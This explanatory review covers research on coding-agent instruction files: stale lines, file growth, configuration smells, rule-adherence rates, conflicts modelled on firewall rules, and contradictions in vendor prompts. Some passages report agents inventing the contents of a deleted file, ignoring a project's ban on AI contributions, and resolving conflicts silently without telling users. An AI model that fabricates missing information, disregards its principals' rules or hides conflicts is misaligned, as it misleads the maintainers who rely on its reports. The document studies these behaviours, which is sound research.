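Whether an agent tells the user about the problem seems to depend partly on when the agent finds it. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its fix, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. Haiku sometimes listed other outdated parts of aghub's CLAUDE.md and often explained that it had left them alone because they were outside the task. Leaving the file unchanged is defensible for an agent asked only to fix a bug, but the next session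 then starts with the same wrong line, and the maintainer sees a correct fix and has no reason to look at the file.

### Why stale conventions and stale paths have different effects

An agent can fully follow a stale convention without causing an error. Python runs print statements as readily as logging calls, so nothing in the project stops the agent from following the file. A stale path, however, is a false claim about the project. An agent that tries to run tests in a folder that doesn't exist will fail and have to search for them. Both experiments tested Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast.

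Lines that state a convention and lines that give a path also apply at different times. In Xu and Wu's projects, every feature required the agent to choose between conventions, so the stale rules applied in every run. A path matters only when the task takes the agent there, which is why the results for Mehtiyev and colleagues' three lines range from almost every run to none.

Wrong paths and wrong conventions also cause different problems. A wrong path wastes a few tool calls, but the final code is usually the same. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical changes, whichever version of the line they had. A wrong convention ends up in the delivered code. Each time an agent follows it, the project gains more code in the old style, until it contains both conventions and the existing code is no longer a clear guide. At that point, even Xu and Wu's sentence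 would help an agent less.

Agents recover from a stale path with little effort partly because the target still exists somewhere. Mehtiyev and colleagues chose only paths that had moved, so that they could write a corrected version. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when the information is gone, by deleting every file that held a number the task required. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight of its trials, but Sonnet did so in only two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex in none. In three of eight trials, Haiku created the missing file and made up its contents. A pointer to a deleted document could therefore do more damage than a pointer to one that has moved, because some agents make up the missing information.

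## Why instruction files grow and what their size costs

Deleting an outdated line would stop agents from following it, but developers rarely delete single instructions. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the commit histories of 1,867 public repositories. A program split each file into instructions and matched them from one version to the next, so a reworded instruction usually counted as the same one.

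### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over the file's life, mostly because a minority of files grew a great deal. The median file ended about 1.2 times as large as it began, and 26.6% of repositories with more than one recorded version lost instructions overall. The median file had 39 instructions in its last version, and a tenth of files had more than 131.

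Developers mostly remove instructions in bulk. Of the roughly 125,000 instructions they removed, 67.2% disappeared in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Developers wrote in only 5% of the commit messages that the file had grown too long, and in none that it had stopped working.

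The files then started growing again. In 52 files with a long enough history, the median number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the first rewrite and by 4.8% afterwards. Some of this growth undid the rewrite. Of the instructions that developers restored after an earlier removal, 60% had been removed in a rewrite.

### Why adding is easier than deleting

Chakrabarti explains the growth by what the person maintaining the file knows:

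1. An agent makes a mistake, and a developer adds a line to prevent it. This takes a minute, and any harm to the other instructions is too small to notice.
2. Months later, somebody wonders whether the project still needs the line. The agent's good behaviour doesn't settle this, because the model might behave the same way without it.
3. Deleting the line and watching what happens is not a reliable test. Two lines can prevent the same mistake, so removing either one changes nothing and removing both brings the mistake back. A maintainer who wanted to be certain would have to test every combination of lines. A file with n instructions has 2ⁿ combinations, which for 39 instructions is about 550 billion.
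4. Knowing the reason makes these tests unnecessary. If the ferry-booking team knows that it added "Store fares as whole cents" because decimals produced wrong refunds, it can check whether that could still happen.
5. Usually nobody wrote the reason down, and the people who knew it forget or leave. Keeping the line is then the safe choice.

The 550 billion is a worst case, since some rules, such as one about fares and one about date pickers, clearly don't overlap. But the basic problem also occurs in conventional software, where developers hesitate to remove settings that someone else introduced.

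Chakrabarti turns this into a formula for survival. Let a be the age of an instruction, counted in commits to its file. The chance that somebody deletes it at that age is

h(a) = s × e^(−b × a)

Here s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and e^(−b × a) is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for it. The chance that the instruction survives to age a is the product of the chances of surviving each commit:

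S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

If developers add A instructions per commit, the expected size of the file after t commits is

A × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)), with S(0) = 1

The best fit to the deletion records has s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering a reason halves about every three commits. An instruction has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit after its arrival and a 0.8% chance at the tenth. These chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so S(a) levels off at 74.5% instead of falling to zero. About three quarters of instructions are therefore never deleted individually. Each commit adds about 0.745 × A permanent instructions, so the file grows linearly.

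Suppose a team adds four instructions per commit. If the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8% regardless of an instruction's age, the file would level off at about 69 instructions. With the chance declining as instructions age, the file would have about 300 after 100 commits and would still be gaining three per commit.

This forecast leaves out rewrites, which usually end the growth in practice. It also depends on how fast the chance of deletion falls. If the decline were slower, every instruction would eventually be deleted and the file would stop growing. Chakrabarti also fitted a curve with a slower decline, but it explained only 29% of the variation in deletion rates, compared with 82% for the curve above. This is good evidence for the curve above within the range of ages in the data, but "never deleted" is an extrapolation because most of the files are young.

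### Other explanations for the same pattern

Developers are more likely to delete new instructions than old ones, which suggests that staleness isn't their main reason for deleting them. Old instructions may be inaccurate, but their age doesn't seem to prompt anyone to remove them. Developers also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people do, perhaps because they remember why they wrote them.

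Limited maintenance time explains part of the pattern. A team that spends the same effort on a longer file will delete a smaller share of it. When a file doubles in size, deletions rise by only about 67%, so each instruction is less likely to be deleted. But among files of similar size, older instructions are still less likely to be deleted than newer ones.

Selection is a harder explanation to dismiss. If some instructions are bad from the start and developers soon delete them, the survivors are mostly good, and the risk of deletion falls with age even though nobody has forgotten anything. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a statistical model of such differences fitted the records worse than a constant risk did, but that result comes from fitting each repository separately. When Chakrabarti fitted all the repositories together, the gap was much smaller, with the selection model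 scoring 0.543 and the forgetting model 0.658 on the same measure.

Ordinary editing could also explain why people delete their own recent lines more often. They often rework what they have just written, and would do so even if they remembered for years why they had added each line. Forgetting is a plausible cause of the growth, but the commit histories alone can't establish it.

### Recording the reason as a comment

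If instruction files grow because the reasons for their instructions are lost, keeping those reasons should stop the growth. Chakrabarti tested this using language models in place of developers. The tests start from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as a set number of sentences or a ban on commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements from a model, called the maintainer, which had to work them out by trial and error.

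In each round, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a response using the current prompt, and a program checks up to two of the hidden requirements. If the response fails, the feedback gives the subject but not the rule, for example that the number of sentences is wrong. A second copy of Haiku with no memory of earlier rounds then adds or deletes instructions. In one version, this second copy must attach a comment to each change that records the failure that prompted it, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses have already failed. Later maintainers read these comments, but the model writing the responses never receives them.

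These are the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks. Excess size is measured against the benchmark's own instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task.

| What the maintainer could read | Final instructions | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments with the reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The comments stopped the growth without making the responses better or worse. The benchmark's own instructions met 85.6% of the requirements in a related test, so although a prompt with comments had about the right number of instructions, many of them must have been the wrong ones. A small excess size therefore shows that a prompt is short, but not that it has the right instructions.

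The form of the comments also mattered. In a shorter test of 15 rounds, prompts had 83.6% excess with free-form notes, 84.1% with no comments, and none with structured comments. Maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks also kept their prompts short, but met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than those who read comments from their own task. A comment such as "because Anna asked for it" may therefore help little. A more useful comment would describe the failure behind the rule and how to tell whether it can still happen.

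Chakrabarti then tried pruning 11 real instruction files that their owners had later rewritten. A model read each repository's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 pruned the files with and without these reasons, and Haiku attempted 37 tasks from the same projects. For each response, two other models judged how many instructions Haiku had followed, out of those the owners kept in their rewrites.

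| File | Mean number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| Rewritten by its owners | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.7% compares the last row with the owners' rewrites. Compared with leaving the file alone, pruning with reasons gained only 2.1 points. With 11 files and one run of each version, that could easily be chance. Removing 6% of a file without reasons also lowered scores as much as the owners' removal of three quarters, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

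If a model can recover plausible reasons for existing instructions from commit messages and old code, the reconstruction still gives a team with a long undocumented file somewhere to start. New instructions need a comment giving the reason when they are written. Few instructions have one at present. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in 0.9% of instructions, although a keyword search misses reasons worded in other ways.

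The comments should stay out of the model's input if possible. When Chakrabarti showed them to the model writing the responses, the prompts ended up larger, but the responses met no more requirements than they did without the comments.

### Six smells in popular projects

Practitioners warn about several problems with instruction files, including growth. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these warnings as configuration smells, patterns that suggest a fault without proving one. The smells come from 14 online articles, six of them published by companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. The study then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 of the most popular projects on GitHub.

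The researchers used a simple count to detect two of the smells. For the other four, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read each file, and one researcher checked everything it flagged to calculate the precision.

| Smell | What it means | How the researchers detected it | Files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats style rules that automatic tools already check | Language model | 62 | 94% |
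| Context bloat | The file is too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | Not measured |
| Skill leakage | Includes instructions for rare, specialised tasks | Language model | 35 | 83% |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | Language model | 28 | 57% |
| Init fossilization | Nobody revised the generated first draft | Only one commit | 24 | Not measured |
| Blind reference | Points to a document without explaining its purpose | Language model | 16 | 88% |

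Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one smell. Skill leakage occurs, for example, in quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, whose AGENTS.md explains how to add support for another operating system. Few tasks involve this, but the model receives the explanation in every session. The explanation would fit better in a skill, which loads only when needed. The maintainers of Google's adk-python later moved a list of style rules, including two-space indentation and a maximum line length, from its AGENTS.md to a skill.

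The figure of 91 measures how often popular projects depart from common advice. Dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether the smells make agents perform worse or check how many smells the language model missed. Some of the tests are also loose. For example, a file with only one commit may still be correct. The prompt for lint leakage gave the model only the instruction file, so the model couldn't check whether the project had a tool that enforced the style rules. If a project has no such tool, its only style rules are the ones in the file.

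The articles may also share sources. Anthropic's documentation recommends fewer than 200 lines and warns that longer files reduce adherence, and the catalogue takes its 200-line limit from that documentation. Ten of the 14 articles warn about long files, but their agreement adds little evidence if most of the writers had read the same page.

### One rule in a longer file

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the advice about length directly. The CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, agents wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions. McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position and other factors over 1,650 sessions with Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models.

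File length made no detectable difference to how often the agent added the comment. It did so for 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. A separate statistical analysis favoured no effect of length by about ten to one. Moving the rule from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file also had no detectable effect, although the experiment could have missed one of up to about six percentage points. Splitting the instructions over several files had no clear effect.

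Adherence did decline during sessions. The odds that the agent added the comment fell by 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. An agent that follows a rule 80% of the time at the start (odds of 4 to 1) would follow it about 69% of the time after ten more functions (odds of about 2.2 to 1).

The results behind that average varied widely between tasks. The odds fell by 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but they did not fall steadily when it added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came early, at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation from an experiment designed to measure it. Ordinary conversations provide some support. In the SEQUOR experiment, which Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*, models followed even a single instruction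 less accurately by the end of 50 turns.

The task mattered more than anything McMillan changed in the file. The agent marked 71.3% of functions while building the dashboard and 45.1% while reorganising an existing sidebar.

These results are evidence against a fixed limit of 200 lines, because they show that extra text doesn't make an agent much more likely to miss a particular rule. But McMillan measured only one simple rule and filled the rest of the file with ordinary project information, so the experiment doesn't show how many rules an agent can follow at once.

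### Many rules at once

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs, and the others required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
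|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Writing the rules as a list, a table or prose didn't change this overall pattern.

Even a very reliable agent will often break at least one rule if there are enough of them. Take the median file in Chakrabarti's data, with 39 instructions, and suppose an agent follows each one 98% of the time. If its failures are independent of one another, the chance that it follows all of them is

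0.98³⁹ ≈ 0.45

An agent with 39 instructions would break at least one in more than half of its runs, and with 131 it would follow them all in only 7%. To follow all 39 in 95% of runs, it would have to follow each one about 99.9% of the time.

The 98% figure is only an illustration. Huang and colleagues gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. They chose the tasks partly for how well they showed differences between models, so the tasks may be harder than everyday work. All the models in these comparisons are older than the ones Xu and Wu tested, and newer models may do better.

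### Why failures are probably not independent

The 45% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An agent could follow each of 39 instructions in exactly 98% of runs and still produce very different results overall:

| How the failures fall | Runs in which the agent follows all 39 |
|---|---|
| All in the same 2% of runs | 98% |
| Independently | 45% |
| Never two in the same run | 22% |

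A single problem can cause several failures at once. If the instruction file doesn't load, the agent can break every rule in it. In a similar case, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents opened the file containing a project's rules about AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

A single error can also break several rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on texts with up to 12 requirements. A model that wrote the wrong number of sentences failed every requirement that depended on that number. Outside such groups of linked requirements, Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. Even so, multiplying average success rates greatly underestimates how often models met every requirement. With eight requirements, models met each one 40.7% of the time on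 average, which would imply success on all eight in 0.08% of texts, but the actual share was 5.7%. Much of this gap probably comes from pooling strong models, which often met all eight, with weak ones that almost never did.

The chance of following each rule also falls as the number of rules grows. In Vasileva's data, each added requirement cut the average success rate per requirement to about 92% of its previous level. Eliav's results point the same way. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as it did at 10, it would have written flawless essays about 77% of the time (0.938⁴), but it did so only 23.8% of the time. The added rules about words were easier than the structural ones, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. However, 40 rules about a single short essay all apply to the same few paragraphs. Rules about tests, commit messages and package managers interfere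 with each other much less, so the decline may be smaller for instruction files.

In real projects, failures seem to cluster in particular instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check 2,053 instructions from real files against the commits agents made while those files were in force. Across the commits relevant to each instruction, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. If failures were random, many more instructions would have been followed only some of the time.

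The split is probably less sharp than it looks in these figures. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so their record couldn't be mixed. A script based on a misreading of its instruction will also tend to give the same wrong verdict every time, and only 71% of the 94 scripts the researchers checked by hand were correct.

Other studies suggest that some rules are hard for every agent. Huang and colleagues found that their 12 models largely agreed on which rules were difficult. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, none of four agents ever obeyed a project's ban on AI contributions unaided, and three of them still never did when the researchers quoted the ban word for word. If an instruction file contains one rule that an agent never follows, and that rule applies to every task, the agent will never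 follow the whole file, however reliably it follows the other 38.

Most tasks also involve only some of the instructions. An agent can't break the rule "Store fares as whole cents" in a session that only edits the home page. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, between 10 and 27 of the 25 to 35 rules could be scored. If 15 rules are relevant and an agent follows each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 15 in 74% of runs.

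### What a shorter file would gain

McMillan's results suggest that cutting background text probably does little for adherence, at least in files under 500 lines. Cutting rules should help more, but counting broken rules exaggerates the benefit. If the ferry-booking team deletes its rule about the date picker, agents can no longer break it, so a larger share of runs will count as flawless even if the pages they produce are worse. A better measure is how much more closely agents follow the remaining rules. Eliav and Vasileva found large gains of this kind in short texts, but the best evidence from real instruction files is Chakrabarti's uncertain estimate of a 2.1-point gain.

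The safest rules to cut are those the model follows anyway. When Chakrabarti removed the benchmark's own instructions one at a time, 17.3% of them were unnecessary because Haiku met the requirement without them.

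## Instructions that conflict with one another

Two instructions can each be accurate and reach the model intact, yet be impossible to follow together. Network administrators have long had this problem with the rules for firewalls, which control the data that enters and leaves a network. Firewall rules are so simple that a program can find every conflict between any two of them, but conflicts in instruction files are much harder to define.

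### Conflicts between firewall rules

A firewall compares each packet, a small unit of network data, with an ordered list of rules. Each rule specifies a type of traffic, the addresses and port numbers at both ends, and whether to accept or deny packets that match. The firewall applies the first matching rule and ignores the rest.

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classifies the ways two firewall rules can interfere. Let M₁ be the set of packets that match the earlier rule and M₂ the set that match the later one.

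| Type | How the sets relate | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | M₂ equals M₁ or lies inside it | Different | The later rule never applies |
| Generalization | M₁ lies inside M₂ | Different | The earlier rule is an exception to the later one |
| Correlation | They overlap, but neither contains the other | Different | The order decides what happens in the overlap |
| Redundancy | One contains or equals the other | Same | Removing one rule changes nothing |

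Suppose one firewall rule denies web traffic from an infected laptop, and a later rule accepts web traffic from the whole office. The later rule is a generalization of the first, and the pair works as intended. If someone swaps the rules, the office rule shadows the laptop rule and the laptop's traffic gets through. Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing as an error but generalization only as a warning, since administrators often want exceptions. They also treat redundancy as an error and correlation as a warning.

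All the rules test the same few fields, and each field has finitely many possible values, so a program can work out exactly how any two rules relate. Al-Shaer and colleagues proved that their list of possible relations is complete. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) also gives the finite range of values as the reason software can detect all four types. The 2005 program checked 90 rules in about a quarter of a second.

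People are much less reliable. Twelve administrators wrote rules to meet a security policy, once for a single firewall and once for a network with three. The program then calculated the anomalies as a share of the rules.

| Experience | One firewall, about 40 rules | Three firewalls, about 90 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Many of these anomalies were redundant rules, which do not change what the firewall accepts. The higher rates for three firewalls suggest that spreading rules over several places causes mistakes, although the larger number of rules may also have contributed.

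Rule sets from real companies are hard to obtain, because companies treat them as secrets. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 84 of them, collected between 2003 and 2005. Wool counted 36 kinds of risky setting instead of the four anomaly types. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination. The number of errors rose with the firewall's complexity C, roughly as

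errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(C) − 10

For one of the two brands in the study, complexity, C, is the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of named network objects. A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22. The companies had all bought software to audit their firewalls, so their error rates may be higher than usual. Wool gave the same warning about a smaller study in 2004.

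### The same conflicts in plain language

Each type of firewall anomaly has a rough counterpart in an instruction file. In the ferry-booking project, the pairs might look like this:

| Type | Earlier line | Later line |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Never commit without asking. | Commit spelling fixes without asking. |
| Generalization | Commit spelling fixes without asking. | Never commit without asking. |
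| Correlation | Ask before editing src/core. | Fix failing tests without asking. |
| Redundancy | Install packages with pnpm. | Use pnpm for all installs. |

The first two rows contain the same sentences in a different order. In a firewall that applies the first matching rule, swapping the equivalent rules would turn a working exception into a rule that never applies. A person would probably read the line about spelling fixes as an exception in either order, and a model might do the same. Nothing in the file guarantees this, because instructions have no such rule for deciding which line takes precedence.

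A program can compare two ranges of port numbers, but nobody can list every situation covered by an instruction such as "Fix failing tests without asking". That instruction conflicts with the rule about src/core only when a fix requires a change there, so someone has to imagine that situation to notice the conflict.

Redundancy is more of a maintenance problem in an instruction file. Two lines about pnpm do no harm while they agree, but if the team moves to another package manager and updates only one line, the two will contradict each other.

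### Within one file and between levels

Some contradictory instructions are only a few lines apart. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed 16 of the 28 conflicts that a model had flagged in popular projects. They give an example from inkline, a library of interface components. Its AGENTS.md gives `packages/ui/components` as the folder for components, but then tells the agent to create each new one in `packages/components`. One of the lines may be left over from an earlier layout, in which case checking the paths would show which to delete.

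Conflicts between levels are harder to see because no single file contains both instructions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a managed file for security policy and company-wide standards, which Claude Code can load alongside personal, project and subfolder files. None of these files overrides another. If a developer's personal file says "Commit after every change" and the project's file says "Never commit without asking", only that developer's agent receives both instructions. Colleagues therefore can't reproduce its behaviour, and a review of the project's files won't reveal the conflict.

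Anthropic's documentation discusses conflicts between instruction files, but Xu and Wu point out that it does not cover conflicts between a file and the code.

### Files for different tools

Many projects keep several instruction files because different tools read files with different names. Shanto and colleagues examined 1,000 repositories, half above the median popularity in their source and half below it. They looked for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, Copilot's instructions and Cursor's older rules file. Of the repositories with any instruction file, 42.2% of the more popular ones and 21.6% of the less popular ones had files in at least two formats.

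These percentages overstate how many projects maintain two separate texts, because a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md still counts as a second format. In Zarzycki's census, only a quarter of the repositories with both files kept separate content in each.

Shanto and colleagues matched sections on the same topic in different files of the same repository to check whether their contents agree. Two people then compared the sections in a random sample of 386 pairs.

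| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible guidance | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent guidance | 62 | 16.1% |
| Contradictory guidance | 0 | 0% |

A pair of sections was divergent if agents following each one would behave differently, and contradictory if one agent could not follow both. `npm install` in one file and `pnpm install` in another count only as divergent, so the absence of contradictions is less reassuring than it sounds. However, about half of the sampled pairs covered different folders or components, where different guidance may be correct.

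In October 2026, Dawarich, an application that records where its user has been, had two conflicting instruction files. Its AGENTS.md specified the program Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while its CLAUDE.md required Biome. With default settings, Codex receives only the first instruction and Claude Code only the second. Neither agent therefore has a conflict to report, but the developers' commits may follow two styles.

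A common remedy for missing instructions can turn this divergence into a conflict. If the team imports AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md, or changes the Claude Code setting so that it reads both files, one model receives both formatting rules. It could run both programs, but Biome might rewrite a file in a way that Prettier's check then rejects. Teams should compare the contents of their files before combining them.

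Such differences are easy to miss because the files often cover the same topics under different headings. In repositories with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, the two files shared a median of 93% of their topics but only 27% of their headings, counting shared items as a proportion of all items in either file. A developer who updates "Running tests" in one file may not notice that "Test commands" in the other needs the same change.

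### Contradictions in the vendor's prompt

A project's instructions also share the model's context with the vendor's system prompt, which most users never read. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for contradictions within the system prompts of three coding agents as they stood in February 2026: Claude Code (1,490 lines), Codex (298) and Google's Gemini CLI (245).

For Claude Code, Mason's method resembled the analysis of firewall rules:

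1. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one with its subject and its force, such as an order, a prohibition or plain information.
2. Five rules defined what to look for, including an order that meets a prohibition, the same subject in two places, and unclear priorities.
3. Comparing every block with every other under every rule would have taken about 15,680 checks. Filters removed pairs with unrelated subjects or compatible force, which left between 100 and 200.
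4. Simple programs handled exact duplicates and unclear priorities, and a language model judged questions of meaning.

The result was 21 hand-labelled patterns. In thirteen, the same constraint appeared in two or three places in slightly different words. For example, the instruction to read a file before editing it appeared in three places. These repetitions resemble redundant firewall rules. Four patterns were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a list of tasks. The general instructions were to use it "VERY frequently", but the instructions for commits and pull requests prohibited it.

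Mason estimates that a program could have found 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. But the estimate assumes that the blocks are already labelled correctly, and labelling them requires a kind of judgment that firewall analysis does not need. The method's error rate is unknown because no second person labelled the blocks and the 21 patterns are both the method's result and the standard for judging it.

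Mason also gave all three prompts to a series of language models, asking each to note anything interesting the previous ones had missed. The models reported 152 findings, with 116 about Claude Code, 15 about Codex and 21 about Gemini CLI. Not all of them were conflicts, and the models rated 41 as merely curious. One clear conflict was in Gemini CLI's prompt, which required both a sentence of explanation before every tool call and replies of fewer than three lines.

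The 152 findings deserve less confidence than the 21 patterns. The first version of *Arbiter*, in March 2026, named human review and agreement between models as safeguards. Mason acknowledged in a corrected version in October that nobody had recorded a verdict on any finding, and that models told not to repeat earlier findings could not have confirmed them.

*Arbiter* analyses only the text of the prompts and doesn't test whether the contradictions affect behaviour. Mason (2026) tested this in *Imperative Interference*, using the same 56 blocks. One test message checked whether a model kept TodoWrite out of its commits. With the English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks, apparently because it treated the specific prohibition as an exception to the general order, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored zero. With a Mandarin translation, the scores were reversed. The effect of the contradiction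 therefore depended on both the model and the language of the prompt.

Mason also removed blocks one at a time. With the English prompt, every removal made Haiku follow the instructions less well on average, even though the prompt contained 21 supposed interference patterns. With the Spanish translation, most removals helped. The study used only 22 test messages, with three trials of each, and the models graded some of their own answers.

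A project's instructions can also contradict the vendor's prompt. The version of that prompt Mason examined discouraged creating new files. A team whose CLAUDE.md asked for a new design note with every feature would have contradicted it without knowing. All three prompts also told the model to persist until the task is finished and to ask when something is ambiguous. A project rule such as "Ask before adding a new dependency" reinforces the second instruction and works against the first.

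### Agents rarely mention a conflict

A conflict does less damage if the agent tells the user about it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether agents do this. It adds contradictory requirements to 100 requests for emails, stories and other texts, each of which already has requirements on content, length, style and so on. For example, a request for exactly five sentences might also ask for at least ten.

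When the researchers asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, strong models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%. F1 falls when a model misses conflicts or raises false alarms, and random guessing would score about 49%. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two limits on length, but 74.6% when the kinds differed.

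The models behaved differently when they simply received the request. When it contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about a conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and chose a solution and explained it in 9%.

Three studies from 2026 found similar silence in other settings:

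- Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as adviser to the buyer and to the seller.
- Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 models on choices such as which tool to call or where to write a file. The conflicting instructions came from up to five sources, including a repository's configuration.
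- *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents saved user preferences that conflicted with a skill file.

| Study | Replies that disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues | 22% (another 36% hinted at a tension) |
| *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* | 11% |
| Laddha and colleagues | At most 2.92% |

When Lee and colleagues asked the models directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models recognized the problem in 72% of answers, so the low rates do not mean that models can't detect conflicts. The form of the reply partly explains the low rates. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, 887 runs ended with a tool call that settled the matter, and 876 of those calls came with no text. Laddha and colleagues' tasks also left little room for comments.

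Coding agents usually write a final summary where they can report a conflict, but how often they do so varies a lot. In Xu and Wu's experiment, which used newer models, Claude Code nearly always mentioned that the instruction file conflicted with the code, and Codex almost never did. That experiment would be worth repeating with two conflicting lines in the same file.

Asking models to report conflicts works, but it can cause false alarms. When He et al. prompted GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it asked for clarification on about 96% of the conflicting requests, but also on about 40% of those without a conflict. At these rates, if one request in ten contained a conflict, about four in five of the model's questions would be unnecessary.

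The wording of an instruction on how to resolve conflicts also matters. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, such an instruction made agents comply more often but mention fewer of the conflicts. The sentence that Xu and Wu tested did not reduce reporting, probably because it also asks for a list of inconsistencies. A team that writes such an instruction should probably use the same sentence to ask agents to report the conflicts they find.

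### Which instruction the model follows

If the agent does not report the conflict, the outcome depends on which line the model follows. The two main studies of instruction order reached different results. A study by He and colleagues found that models were more likely to satisfy the later of two conflicting requirements, whether it was the original or the added one. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model.

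Neither result seems to be due to chance, since Laddha and colleagues scored nearly 1.9 million replies and He and colleagues tested both orders. But the studies used different tasks, models and scoring methods, and nobody has shown which of these differences matters. He and colleagues had older models write texts that had to meet many requirements, and used a language model to judge the results. Laddha and colleagues gave short, mutually exclusive instructions and scored the replies with ordinary code.

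Laddha and colleagues also found that the boundary between messages matters. When the two lines arrived in separate messages, the first took precedence only 23% to 63% of the time. So it is unsafe to claim, even of a single model, that it generally favours the latest instruction or the earliest.

OpenAI expects Codex to favour the most specific AGENTS.md because it comes last in the combined message. If Codex's models behaved like those Laddha and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, they would usually follow the general file instead. Codex's models may well behave differently, but OpenAI's documentation alone doesn't establish that they do.

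When the instruction file conflicts with the vendor's prompt, the outcome also depends on the model, because the file arrives as a user message and the prompt as a system message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the two roles. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others the role made no difference.

When conflicting instructions are looser, a model can do more than follow one and ignore the other. When Lee and colleagues gave models opposing roles, the models took one side in 45% of replies, compromised in 30% and answered separately for each role in 23%. Of the compromises, 35% still leaned towards one role. "Be thorough" and "Be brief" would probably produce a similar mixture, and a developer would struggle to tell from a single reply which instruction the agent had followed.

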